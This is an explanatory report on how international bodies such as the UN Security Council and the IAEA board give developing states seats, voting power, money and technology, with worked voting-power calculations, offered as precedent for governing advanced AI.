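# Special treatment of developing states in international AI governance bodies

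## What special treatment means and which states can claim it

Many international treaties give developing countries better terms than other members, which is generally called special treatment. It can mean seats on a governing body, duties that are lighter or start later, money, or access to technology.

A treaty on advanced AI would raise the same issue. Only a few countries have companies that build frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, but most other states would also be subject to the treaty's rules. The issue is how much say those states should have in decisions under the treaty, and on what terms they should join.

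No international body yet has binding powers over advanced AI. UN News (2025) reported that effective, internationally agreed rules had not kept pace with the spread of AI tools. A year later, Koh and Walton (2026) were still calling for urgent legal efforts in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*. Existing initiatives leave out most developing countries. A 2024 United Nations report examined seven prominent non-UN AI initiatives and found that seven countries, all developed, belonged to all of them, while 118, mostly in the global South, belonged to none.

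Older treaties are therefore the main evidence on how special treatment works. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, point out that states have governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) says that rapid progress on AI governance may become politically possible only in a crisis. Negotiators in a hurry would probably copy rules on seats and money they already know.

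### Four kinds of special treatment

- Seats: the board of the Adaptation Fund, which pays for projects that help poorer countries cope with climate change, keeps one seat for the least developed countries and one for small island states.
- Lighter or later duties: a developed member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must cap certain farm subsidies at 5% of the value of production, while a developing member may go up to 10%, an example from The Loop's *The unmaking of developing countries' special rights in global trade politics*.
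- Money: a fund under the ozone treaty pays the extra costs that developing countries bear when they give up ozone-destroying chemicals.
- Access to technology: members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) promise to help each other obtain equipment and know-how for peaceful nuclear energy, with an eye to the needs of developing regions.

Developing states often receive money and technology together as capacity-building, which is training, funds, equipment and advice that help a state carry out an agreement or benefit from it.

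Seats differ from other forms of special treatment because they are scarce. Every developing country can use a longer deadline at the same time, but only one state or small group can fill each seat. Seats also give states a say in future decisions. A state that wins a generous deadline but no seat has good terms now but little control over whether the members later change them.

### Why the dispute is about the council

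Most treaty bodies have three organs. A conference of all the parties meets, often once a year, to settle broad policy. A much smaller council, which some treaties call a board or an executive committee, meets more often and handles business between conferences. A secretariat of paid staff prepares papers and carries out decisions but has no vote.

Developing countries rarely need special treatment in the conference, because they outnumber developed countries. *Voting rights in treaties* (Schouten, Balasubramaniam and Love, 2024) compares the voting articles of many agreements and finds that each state typically has one vote. The main exception lets a bloc such as the European Union cast its members' votes for them. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough research note that relies partly on conversations with language models,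 estimates that about a fifth of organisations had weighted votes in the decades after the Second World War. Most of the rest gave members equal votes and decided by majority or unanimity.

Giving each state one vote favours large coalitions. The Group of 77 (G77), the main negotiating bloc of developing countries at the UN, has 134 members. A two-thirds majority of all 193 UN members requires 129 votes, so the G77 could reach it alone if its members voted together.

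None of that helps on a council where most states have no seat. The UN Security Council has 15 members, so 178 states have no seat when it makes decisions that bind them. Councils also tend to handle the work that affects a state directly, such as reviewing inspections, approving projects or judging a breach of the rules.

A council seat can even give a state power over a treaty's text. The NPT's amendment rule, which Schouten and colleagues reproduce, requires approval by a majority of all the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every other party that sits on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) when the proposed amendment is circulated. A developing country among those board members can block the amendment alone, but it has no such veto over amendments circulated while it is off the board.

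### How states get seats and how long they keep them

A designated seat goes without an open election to a named state, or to one that meets a test such as technical advancement. The five permanent seats on the Security Council are the best-known example. A rotating seat passes from one state to another after a fixed term, by election or by agreement within a group. A reserved seat is open only to states in a stated category, such as the least developed countries. Reserved seats usually rotate too, among the states in the category.

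The length of a term affects how often each state can serve. If a council has twelve rotating seats with three-year terms, four fall vacant each year, and 160 states sharing them evenly would each serve once every 40 years. In practice, large states stand more often and win more often. A ban on immediate re-election ensures turnover, but a state can run again after a gap, so the ban does not guarantee that small states get a turn.

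Some bodies let more than one state share a seat. On some boards, the alternate, who takes part when the regular member is absent, comes from a different country. At the International Monetary Fund, according to Forethought, large members have their own executive director, while small members form constituencies, each of which elects one director to cast all its members' votes. This gives every member some representation, but at the World Bank a director cannot split the votes. If five countries in a constituency favour a loan policy and two oppose it, all seven countries' votes go the same way.

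### Which states count as developing

If a treaty reserves a seat for developing countries, its drafters have to decide which countries qualify. The United Nations' *Update of the regional groupings for the SDG report and database 2017* acknowledges that the UN system has no established convention for calling countries "developed" or "developing". Drafters therefore use an existing category or write their own test.

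The strictest class is the least developed countries (LDCs), a list that the UN General Assembly created in 1971. A committee of independent experts reviews it every three years against three criteria, which UNCTAD's *UN list of least developed countries* sets out:

| Criterion | To join the list | To leave the list |
|---|---|---|
| Gross national income per person, three-year average | $1,088 or less | $1,306 or more |
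| Human assets index (health and education) | 60 or less | 66 or more |
| Economic and environmental vulnerability index | 36 or more | 32 or less |

A country can join the UN list of least developed countries only if it meets all three thresholds in one review and consents. To leave, or "graduate", it must normally pass two of the three leaving thresholds in two consecutive reviews. It can also graduate on income alone if its income per person stays above $3,918. The gap between the joining and leaving thresholds keeps countries from leaving and rejoining the list because of short-term setbacks such as a bad harvest.

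When a country leaves the LDC list is partly a matter of negotiation, even though the category has published numerical thresholds. Laos graduated on 24 November 2026, and the WTO (2026) counts 43 countries still on the list. Bangladesh and Nepal were due to leave the same year, but both asked for more time, and the General Assembly gave each of them three more years, as reported in Xinhua's *UN grants Bangladesh 3-year extension for LDC graduation* (2026). They had good reason to ask, since LDC status brings duty-free and quota-free access to the European market. The experts recommended Tuvalu's graduation in 2012, but the UN's Economic and Social Council keeps putting off a decision.

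Small island developing states (SIDS) are a more loosely defined class. The United Nations' *Small Island Developing States* lists 39, seven of them also LDCs. It includes Singapore, one of the world's richest countries, and Guyana and Suriname, which are on the South American mainland. A United Nations report cites the expert committee's view that the term has no accepted definition and that states in practice select themselves. UNCTAD's *What makes a SIDS a SIDS* puts the number between 18 and 58, depending on the criteria.

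The G77 is a political alliance and applies no income test. Seventy-seven developing countries founded it in 1964, at the end of the first UN conference on trade and development, and it kept its name as it grew. It often speaks jointly with China. Its chair rotates each year among Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean, and Uruguay is chair for 2026. The group's strength is in negotiating treaties, but once a treaty is in force, elected seats usually go to regions.

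The UN has five regional groups, which are meant to distribute seats fairly by geography, according to the United Nations' *Groups of Member States*. Membership depends on geography and partly on the old Cold War divide. The table compares the official lists of LDCs and SIDS with the groups in which states stand for election, using the United Nations' *Regional groups of Member States*.

| Regional group | UN members | LDCs | SIDS |
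|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 32 | 6 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 10 | 15 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 1 | 16 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 193 | 43 | 37 |

(Two of the 39 SIDS, the Cook Islands and Niue, are not UN members.)

Regional groups include states at different levels of development. The Asia-Pacific group contains Afghanistan and Nepal, but also Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Saudi Arabia, so a council could fill three Asia-Pacific seats with wealthy states and still follow its rules. Reserving a seat by development class can skew regional balance instead. Since 32 of the 43 LDCs are African, African states would hold an evenly rotating LDC seat about three-quarters of the time. Regional groups also vary from body to body. UNODA's *Regional Groups* lists Japan with the Western states at the Conference on Disarmament,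 and China in a "Group of One".

Other treaties classify states in their own ways. The 1992 climate convention lists the industrialized countries in an annex. This makes each state's duties certain, but the list can become outdated. South Korea and Singapore have grown rich and are still not on it. According to the WTO, its members announce for themselves whether they are developed or developing, although others can challenge a member that uses the easier terms. The TFA Database's *Developing Members*, a list for the WTO's agreement on customs procedures, has 90 entries, including China, Israel, Chile and Hong Kong. The status of the larger economies has long been disputed.

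None of the tests described here measures anything related to AI. China, a developing member at the WTO, is home to leading AI developers. Tuvalu and Brazil are both developing countries by most definitions, yet they would want very different things from an AI treaty. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) argues that concentrated infrastructure, capital and models are widening the differences among developing countries, and that many of them depend on a handful of countries and large firms. An AI body that borrowed one of the existing classes would get a list that states already accept, but the states on it would not necessarily be those with the least access to AI.

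### Voting power

Even a state that wins a seat may have less influence than its vote suggests. Political scientists and economists measure this with an index that Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published in 1954. Imagine that the members of a council line up and vote yes one after another. At some point the votes so far become enough to pass the proposal, and the member whose vote gets it there is the pivotal voter, in the terms of Macmillan's *Review Vocabulary*, a textbook glossary. A member's voting power on the Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which that member is pivotal:

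voting power = orders in which the member is pivotal ÷ *n*!

Here *n* is the number of members, and *n*! (*n* factorial) is the number of orders in which they can line up.

Suppose a council has three states, A, B and C, with one vote each, and two votes pass a proposal. If the states vote yes one at a time, the second is pivotal because its vote passes the proposal. Each state comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a voting power of one-third. If A is then given a veto, a proposal needs two votes, including A's.

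| Order | Pivotal voter | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B | B supplies the second vote, and A has already agreed |
| A, C, B | C | C supplies the second vote, and A has already agreed |
| B, A, C | A | A supplies the second vote |
| C, A, B | A | A supplies the second vote |
| B, C, A | A | Two votes are in, but the proposal fails without A |
| C, B, A | A | Two votes are in, but the proposal fails without A |

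A is pivotal in four of the six orders, so its voting power is two-thirds. B and C have one-sixth each. Each state still has one vote, but A now has four times as much power as either B or C.

Members with unequal shares of a weighted vote can still have equal power. *Voting Power*, a scholarly overview, gives the example of three council members with 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes under simple majority rule. Any two of them can pass a proposal, so the member with 15% has as much power as the member with 48%.

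The index treats every order as equally likely and ignores alliances, aid and threats, all of which matter when a small state votes against a large one. Because it measures only the rules, it is most useful for comparing designs. In the three-state council, for instance, B and C could ask for vetoes of their own. If they got them, every proposal would need all three votes, the last state in line would always be pivotal, and each state's index would return to one-third. However, any one of them could then stop the council from acting.

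## The Security Council's ten rotating seats

The UN Security Council, whose decisions bind every UN member, can order sanctions and authorize the use of force. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have permanent seats, and the other ten members hold rotating ones. Because some of the rotating seats go to new states every year, researchers can compare what a state received before, during and after its time on the Council.

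### The seat formula

Under Article 23 of the United Nations Charter, the General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote, elects states to the ten rotating seats. Terms last two years, with no immediate re-election, and the Assembly fills five of the seats each year. It must consider first what the candidates have contributed to peace and security, and also "equitable geographical distribution", which the Charter does not define. Article 23 has no test of wealth or development.

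The first Security Council had six elected members. In 1946, two of those seats went to Latin America and one each to the Middle East, Eastern Europe, Western Europe and the British Commonwealth, according to *Security Council Elections 2026* (2026) by Security Council Report, a non-profit group that follows the council. Over the next two decades, UN membership grew from 51 states to 117, and the share from Africa, Asia and the Caribbean rose from a quarter to about half. The General Assembly voted in 1963 to add four elected seats. The Charter amendment came into force in 1965, and the larger council first met in 1966.

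The same Assembly resolution divided the ten seats by region. Africa and Asia share five, in practice three for Africa and two for Asia. Latin America and the Caribbean have two, Western Europe and others have two, and Eastern Europe has one. States have also agreed that Africa and Asia take turns supplying an Arab member, although nobody has found a written record of the agreement. An Arab state has sat on the council continuously since 1968.

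### Waiting for a turn

Africa has the most orderly rotation. Its 54 states belong to five subregions. In every odd year, West Africa fills one seat, and North and Central Africa take turns filling a second. East and Southern Africa take turns filling the third in even years. Subregional groups pick the candidates, African diplomats in New York review them, and a committee of African Union (AU) ministers vets the list before the AU's Executive Council endorses it. Zimbabwe got its endorsement in February 2024. PassBlue's *Five New Countries Elected to the UN Security Council’s 2027-28 Term* (2026) reports that Zimbabwe won its seat unopposed in June 2026 with 182 votes.

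An unopposed candidate still needs two-thirds of the votes cast, but none has ever fallen short. Running unopposed also saves money, because candidates in contested races send envoys to foreign capitals, and some offer development aid in return for votes.

African states sometimes run against the endorsed candidate. Mauritius beat Sudan in 2000, and Djibouti took Kenya to a second ballot in 2020. When a slate has only one name per seat, the Assembly has little chance to reject a government. Rwanda's Hutu extremist government held a council seat during the 1994 genocide against the Tutsi (Security Council Report, *From the Margins to the Center*, 2025).

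How long should an African state expect to wait? Three seats with two-year terms produce 1.5 vacancies a year:

54 states ÷ 1.5 vacancies a year = 36 years

If African states took equal turns, each would serve two years in every 36. Zimbabwe's last term began in 1991 and its next begins in January 2027, 36 years later, but its first two terms began only eight years apart. The average also combines subregions with different schedules. West Africa has a vacancy every two years, and each of the other African subregions has one every four.

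The table repeats the calculation for the other regions and compares it with the record. *Significant drop, since 2000, in number of States never elected* (Sievers and Daws, 2024) counted 61 UN members that would never have served as of 2025. Latvia has since joined the Council, and Kyrgyzstan will join in January 2027, which will leave 59.

| Region | Elected seats | Eligible states | Average wait with equal turns | States that have never served |
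|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 3 | 54 | 36 years | 9 |
| Asia-Pacific | 2 | 53 | 53 years | 27 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 | 22 | 44 years | 6 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 2 | 33 | 33 years | 11 |
| Western Europe and others | 2 | 26 | 26 years | 6 |

(Eligible states exclude the five permanent members. Security Council Report names eight African states that have never served, one fewer than Sievers and Daws.)

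The wealthy Western group has the shortest wait for a seat. Africa's wait is slightly longer than Latin America's, yet only a sixth of African states have never served, compared with a third in Latin America and the Caribbean, likely because African states rotate. The Asia-Pacific group has no formal rotation, and about half its eligible states have never had a seat. The group has filled roughly 60 terms since 1966, enough for every eligible state to have served once, but Japan has served 24 years in all, and India and Pakistan 16 each.

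Some of the gap has other causes. Several states joined the UN late, and Sievers and Daws point out that very small countries may not run because council work takes more money and diplomats than they have. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, with about 112,000 people, is the smallest state ever elected.

Large African states have also become less willing to wait their turn. South Africa served three terms between 2007 and 2020, and Nigeria returned in 2014 after only two years off the Council.

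### What one elected vote is worth

Procedural decisions need any nine of the fifteen votes, so every member has equal voting power, about 6.7%. Other decisions need nine votes including those of all five permanent members, which gives each of the five a veto.

On the Shapley–Shubik index, an elected member casts the deciding vote only if it votes ninth, after all five permanent members and three of the other nine elected members.

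There are 84 ways to pick those three. The eight earlier voters can line up in 8! orders and the six later voters in 6!, while the whole council can line up in 15! orders, about 1.3 trillion:

voting power of an elected member = 84 × 8! × 6! ÷ 15! = 0.19%

The ten elected members together have 1.9% of the voting power. Each permanent member has 19.6%, about 105 times as much as an elected member.

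Enlargement added four seats, which let more states in but took almost no power from the permanent five. On the old council, which had eleven members and required seven votes, the same method gives each elected member 0.22% of the power and all six together 1.3%.

The index allows only for yes or no votes, but a permanent member can also abstain without blocking a resolution. For each one that abstains, the sponsors need one more vote from an elected member. In February 2025 the council adopted a US text on Ukraine with ten votes while its five European members, including France and the United Kingdom, abstained.

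Elected members can also block a proposal as a group. If seven of them withhold their votes, the proposal gets at most eight votes and fails, even if all five permanent members support it. The three African members would need four allies to do this.

### Influence before the vote

Members do much of their bargaining while drafting a text. The member that leads on a subject, known as the penholder, writes the draft, runs the negotiations and usually speaks first in meetings. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had taken this role on most conflicts by the late 2000s, according to Security Council Report's *The Security Council and the Power of the Pen* (2026). They often agreed a draft with China and Russia before the elected members saw it. *Global South Representation Won't Fix the World Order Without Power Redistribution* (Garcia, 2026) makes a similar point about financial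 institutions, where control of the agenda matters as well as votes.

Elected members have gained some influence over drafting. West African members have led or shared the drafting on the UN's office for West Africa and the Sahel since 2016. More elected members now draft jointly with one of the three Western powers, but those powers still decide when to share the work and with whom, and they tend to choose members who already agree with them. Short terms also handicap elected members, because their diplomats take much of what they have learned with them when they leave.

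The African members have partly overcome this by acting as a bloc. In March 2011 Gabon, Nigeria and South Africa voted to authorize force in Libya, although the AU opposed outside military intervention. The AU concluded that a united African position might have changed the outcome. Since 2013 the three African members, known as the A3, have coordinated more closely with the AU and one another. Other members now treat A3 support as a practical requirement for any text on an African issue. Successive African members also pursued UN funding for AU peace operations, which the AU first requested in 2007. The council adopted a resolution on it in December 2023.

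Even when the elected members work together, a permanent member can block them. In March 2024 all ten jointly drafted a resolution calling for a ceasefire in Gaza during Ramadan, and the council adopted it. They later wrote three more drafts on Gaza, and the United States vetoed all three, although each won 14 votes.

### Aid and loans to members

A seat may bring a country more aid even if its vote has little formal power. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker, 2006) compares the aid developing countries received in years on and off the council, using records from 1946 to 2001. US aid rose by 59% when a country joined, and UN aid by 8%. For a typical developing country, this meant about $16 million more a year from the United States and $1 million more from the UN. In years when the council was prominent in the news, the gains were $45 million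 and $8 million.

The timing of the aid is the study's most persuasive evidence. Aid rose in the year a country was elected to the council, stayed high during its term and fell back almost as soon as it left. A lasting change, such as a friendlier government, would not normally produce that pattern. The rise in aid does not prove that a member changed its vote, although the study's title mentions bribery. Regular contact with US diplomats might also help a country get aid without any bargain.

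Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland looked for similar effects in lending. Their *Development Aid and International Politics* (2009) covered 157 countries from 1970 to 2004 and found that elected council members received more World Bank projects, but not larger loans. They found in *Global Horse Trading* (2009) that members were also more likely to take part in International Monetary Fund (IMF) programmes. Their *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (2015) examined up to 314 loan arrangements and found that council members faced about 30% fewer policy conditions. They argue that the IMF's main shareholders use easier terms to gain influence on the council.

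The main difficulty with all this research is that states do not join the council at random. *The Determinants of Election to the United Nations Security Council* (Dreher et al., 2012) found that populous countries win seats more often and countries at war less often. Those traits could also affect the aid and loans a country receives. Comparing a country with itself at other times removes the effect of fixed traits, but not of changes that coincide with its candidacy. Africa offers a cleaner test because rotation largely determines when a state serves.

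In *The Pernicious Consequences of UN Security Council Membership* (2010), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith compared elected states with similar states that had not served. Over the two-year term and the two years after it, the elected states' economies shrank by 3.5% relative to the others. The elected states also became less democratic and restricted the press more, and the damage was greatest in countries that were not democracies to begin with. One explanation is that easy money from abroad lets a ruler reward supporters and put off reform.

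In *Misplaced Blame* (2013), Omar Bashir and Darren Lim disputed the role of aid. Matching has a weakness here too, because it accounts only for differences that researchers measure, and a government that seeks a council seat may differ from its neighbours in other ways. In *Geopolitics, Aid, and Growth* (2018), Dreher, Eichenauer and Gehring tested a narrower claim and found that aid committed while a country was on the council did less for growth than other aid. The result also held when they looked only at Africa. The evidence that members get more aid and easier loans is therefore stronger than the evidence that membership itself makes them poorer or less free.

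### Reform talks

African governments want permanent seats as well as elected ones. Since 2005, the AU has called for at least two, with the same veto as the existing five. At the General Assembly in September 2026, most African leaders were still demanding permanent seats, according to ABC News' *A (permanent) seat at the table of power* (2026). The United States said in 2024, under President Biden, that it would support two permanent African seats, but without a veto. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan, which want permanent seats themselves, also back a permanent African seat, according to allAfrica's *Brazil, Germany, 2 Others Back Permanent African Seat On UN Security Council* (2026).

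A permanent seat without a veto would carry no more voting power than an elected one. But its holder would never have to wait for a turn, and its diplomats could build up the experience that elected members lose. If two African states took permanent seats and Africa kept its three elected seats, the average wait for the other 52 would fall only from 36 years to just under 35. Two more elected seats would cut the average wait for all 54 to less than 22 years.

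The talks have moved slowly. In August 2025 the Assembly carried them over to its next session, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Japan, speaking also for Brazil, Germany and India, complained that the session had produced no substantial results and asked for negotiations on a written text, with deadlines. The Arab states want a permanent seat. A year later South Africa was still using the talks to press the AU's position, according to allAfrica's *SA Pushes for Permanent African Representation On UN Security Council* (2026). Any new seat requires a Charter amendment, which two-thirds of UN members must ratify, including all five permanent members.

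## Nuclear treaties: seats on the IAEA board and the promise of technology

A state can earn a seat on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) through technical skill. The agency, which began work in 1957, helps its members use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and inspects nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. Each of its about 180 members has a vote in the General Conference, which meets once a year.

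Between conferences, a 35-member Board of Governors is in charge. It approves inspection agreements and aid projects, draws up the budget, and appoints the Director General with the conference's approval. It can also report a state to the Security Council for breaking its inspection agreement.

### The seat formula

Article VI of the IAEA Statute sets out four steps for filling the board:

1. The outgoing board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", which includes the production of source materials such as uranium.
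2. The Statute divides the world into eight areas. If an area has none of the ten, the board also designates that area's most advanced member.
3. The General Conference elects 20 members, a fixed number from each area except North America.
4. The conference elects two more members to floating seats, which several areas share.

The number of designated seats depends on where the ten most advanced members are. At present three areas get a seat through the regional guarantee in step 2, so there are 13 designated seats and 35 board seats in all. The table shows the quotas beside the designated members listed in the IAEA's *Election of Members of the Board of Governors* (2025) and in Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA wraps annual conference with key nuclear resolutions* (2025).

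| Area | Designated members, 2025–26 | Regular elected seats |
|---|---|---|
| North America | Canada, United States | 0 |
| Latin America | Brazil | 5 |
| Western Europe | France, Germany, Netherlands, United Kingdom | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | Russia | 3 |
| Africa | South Africa | 4 |
| Middle East and South Asia | India | 2 |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | Australia | 1 |
| Far East | China, Japan | 1 |
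| Total | 13 | 20 |

Both floating seats are open to the Middle East and South Asia and to South East Asia and the Pacific. The Far East can also compete for one, and Africa for the other. No seat depends on a country's level of development. In September 2026 the conference elected both Malaysia and New Zealand, according to Yicai's *国际原子能机构新增11个理事会成员国* (2026). South East Asia and the Pacific has only one regular seat, so one of them must have taken a floating seat that a poorer African or Asian country could have filled.

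Designated members serve for one year, but the board can designate the same states every year. Elected members serve for two years and cannot win the same kind of seat again for the next term. The conference fills 11 elected seats a year, and the states it chose in September 2025 included Niger, Peru and Togo (IAEA, 2025). If the roughly 167 members without a designated seat took equal turns, each would serve two years in about every 15. By comparison, the shortest average wait for an elected seat on the Security Council is 26 years, in the Western group.

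### Votes on the board

Every member of the board has one vote and none has a veto. Most decisions need a simple majority of those present and voting, so abstentions do not count. In June 2026 the board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to order Iran to account for its enriched uranium, as reported in ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA Board of Governors passes resolution ordering Iran disclosure* (2026). Niger voted against, along with China and Russia.

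The 35 members of the IAEA board have equal votes and no vetoes, so each has 1/35, or 2.9%, of the voting power. That is about 15 times the voting power of an elected member of the Security Council.

Developing countries, counting China, held 19 of the board's 35 seats in 2025–26, enough for a simple majority if they voted together. But the budget needs two-thirds of those voting, so if all 35 members vote, 24 must agree and any 12 can block it. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and the eight West European members together had 12 votes. According to *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew 2026), a history of the board's composition, Belgium said in 1985 that no reform of the board had a chance unless it kept this "blocking third".

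### Developing countries with designated seats

Brazil, China, India and South Africa all held designated seats in 2025–26. Most developing countries that have held such seats did so through the regional guarantee. Brazil, India and South Africa sat on the first board in 1957 as the most advanced members in their areas. Since then, the agency has not distinguished between members that qualify worldwide and those that qualify through their area. India, which has nuclear weapons and builds its own reactors, may now be among the top ten worldwide.

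When China joined the IAEA in 1984, it got a board seat through an amendment that raised the number of globally designated members from nine to ten. The board agreed to the change "unanimously and even without any discussion." By then, African and Asian members had spent seven years asking unsuccessfully for more elected seats.

Latin America's designated seat passes between Argentina and Brazil by informal arrangement. Mayhew's lists for 1957, 1963 and 1973 show one of them in the designated seat and the other in an elected seat each time. In 2025–26, Brazil held the designated seat and Argentina held an elected one. In September 2026, Brazil won an elected seat instead. The arrangement keeps both countries on the board most of the time, but it leaves the rest of Latin America with four elected seats to share instead of five.

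Politics can outweigh the technical test. In 1977 the board dropped South Africa, then under apartheid, and gave Africa's designated seat to Egypt, although South Africa had the more advanced nuclear industry. The board has not dropped Russia, however, since it invaded Ukraine. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 8* (June 2026) acknowledged that the new designations followed Article VI but called Russia's conduct as a designated member unacceptable.

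Members have also failed to agree on how to measure technical advancement. A working group in 1988 compared six ways of allocating seats, including by population, nuclear power, research capability and financial contributions, and concluded that no single factor was enough. In the 1990s a group of experts found fair support for a list of indicators but could not agree on how to weight them. An AI body that allocated seats by technical advancement would face the same problem.

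### From an informal promise to fixed quotas

The original Statute provided for ten elected members, chosen with "due regard to equitable representation". Seven seats went to particular areas and three were floating. According to a South African delegate, the negotiators had an unwritten understanding that one floating seat would go to Africa and the Middle East, which then formed a single area, and two to Latin America.

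The understanding failed at the first election, in 1957. Egypt won the regular seat for Africa and the Middle East, but Morocco lost its bid for a floating one. In 1961 the conference adopted an amendment that added two elected seats and guaranteed three for Africa and the Middle East, but at the same session it elected no African country to the board. India's delegate called this "somewhat amazing, to put it mildly". The board then invited Ghana and Tunisia to take part without a vote, which a few members called "second-class membership".

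After the amendment took effect in 1963, the conference had to fill the quota and elected Congo, Iran and Morocco. A further enlargement in 1973 made Africa a separate area with four elected seats. The written quotas secured representation for African states that the general principle and the private understanding had not.

### The enlargement that has not taken effect

In 1977 Bangladesh, Egypt, Libya, Nigeria and Pakistan asked for five more elected seats on the IAEA board, three for Africa and two for the Middle East and South Asia. Africa had 25 of the agency's 109 members, or 23%, but only 15% of the board seats. The United States replied that technical advancement and financial support should count as well as geography. Niger objected that regions with the main uranium producers would then have no voice.

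During the 22-year argument, supporters cut their request to one seat for each area but still could not win agreement. Opponents argued that a larger board would be slower and less able to reach consensus. They also feared that every other area would ask for more seats.

The amendment that the conference finally adopted in October 1999 would enlarge the board from 35 members to 43. Five of the new seats would be designated, for a total of 18, and three would be elected, for a total of 25. The average wait for an elected seat would fall only from about 15 years to 13, although the IAEA's legal office presents the amendment as a way to give more members a chance to serve.

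Two conditions have kept the amendment from taking effect. One is that two-thirds of the agency's members must accept it. Mayhew found that only 68 had done so by 2025, when 120 were needed. The number needed rises as more states join the agency; in 2007 it was 96. Acceptances rose by only eight between 2017 and 2025, about one a year. At that pace, the remaining 52 would take about 50 years, even if no more states joined.

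Members must also agree on a list that assigns every state to an area. Both the board and the conference have to approve it by 90% of those present and voting, so four votes against would defeat it on a full board. The main difficulty is where to place Israel. In 1998 the Arab members said they could accept any solution that did not put Israel in the Middle East and South Asia group before a comprehensive peace. The high threshold met their concern, but it also gave small minorities the power to block the whole enlargement.

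States without an area cannot stand for election. There were 17 such states in 2023, and Mayhew counted 12 in September 2026. The regional groups decide whom to admit and can refuse any applicant. Kazakhstan had been trying to join a group for more than 30 years when, in 2025, it threatened to run against the Philippines for the Far East's elected seat. The Far East group admitted Kazakhstan after negotiations on the conference floor.

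The board now includes a smaller share of the agency's members than it used to. It had 23 of 60 members in 1957, 34 of 103 in 1973, and has 35 of about 180 today. Some governments consider the 1999 amendment out of date, but most of the states not assigned to an area want members to bring it into force before renegotiating the formula for seats.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Only the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states under the treaty: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA inspections of all their nuclear material. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid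 Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

In return, the states without nuclear weapons received two main promises:

- Article IV recognizes an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, so long as a state keeps its promise not to build weapons. Parties able to do so must help others develop it.
- Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament.

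Some of these duties are easier to enforce than others. Inspectors can measure uranium and compare the result with a state's declaration, but Article IV sets no amount of aid and Article VI has no deadline. Article V promised cheap access to nuclear explosions for civil engineering, such as digging canals. The idea proved impractical, and no state ever received the service.

The bargain also affected the board. At a conference in 1968, states without nuclear weapons noted that the NPT would give the agency much more work and asked for a board that reflected a wide range of developing countries. That request led to the board's enlargement in 1973. But a seat does not depend on joining the NPT. India refused to join and tested a nuclear device in 1974, yet it has kept a designated seat because those seats are assigned on technical grounds.

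### Technical cooperation and who pays for it

The IAEA provides much of its help through technical cooperation, which includes training, expert visits and equipment. Most of the money goes to health, food and farming, and nuclear safety. A typical project might train radiotherapy staff or help farmers control insects by releasing sterilized males. Few projects involve nuclear power or the production of nuclear fuel.

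A government proposes technical cooperation projects, usually within a plan it has agreed with the IAEA. Agency staff check that each project is feasible, safe and peaceful. The board's technical cooperation committee then reviews the programme of projects, and the board approves it, normally in two-year cycles. Under Article XI of the Statute, the board must consider whether a project is useful and whether its plans, funds and technical staff are adequate. It must also take account of the special needs of poorer regions.

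The Statute forbids the agency to make aid subject to political conditions that are incompatible with the Statute's terms, but the board has sometimes refused or suspended aid. It suspended non-medical aid to North Korea in June 1994, and North Korea left the agency within days. In 2006 the board declined to approve safety assistance for a heavy-water reactor that Iran was building at Arak, because such a reactor can produce plutonium suitable for weapons. The following year it suspended 22 of Iran's 55 aid projects after the Security Council imposed sanctions.

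Members fund technical cooperation projects mainly through voluntary contributions. Their annual target in the mid-2020s has been roughly €90 million to €100 million. Members must also pay into the regular budget of more than €400 million, according to a scale based largely on national income. Inspections take more than €150 million of that budget, which also pays the staff who manage technical cooperation.

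The difference comes from the Statute, which treats inspections as an administrative expense that all members must share. Developing countries object that the agency exists to spread peaceful technology as well as to prevent its misuse, so both tasks should have secure funding. They ask for resources that are "sufficient, assured and predictable". Relying on annual pledges makes it hard to plan projects that take years, such as building a cancer centre.

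Donors answer that inspections protect every member, while a project mainly benefits the country that receives it. They also value the control that voluntary funding gives them. Each year the board approves some projects without funding, and these wait until a donor chooses to pay for them. In 2010 the United States created another channel, the Peaceful Uses Initiative, through which governments can fund particular projects. The initiative raises more money but lets donors decide which approved projects go ahead.

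Members have found partial compromises. Each government has a suggested contribution toward the fund's target, proportional to its compulsory dues, and in recent years members have usually paid more than 90% of the target. Recipients contribute 5% of the cost of their national projects. In 2003 developing countries accepted a larger inspection budget in a package that also raised the target for technical cooperation. Their votes on the budget gave them some leverage over aid, although contributions to the fund remained voluntary.

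### Export controls

Most nuclear equipment reaches developing countries through trade, and the main exporters set the terms of that trade outside the IAEA. India's 1974 test used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. In response, seven supplier countries began meeting in London in 1975 and formed what is now the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which has 48 member governments.

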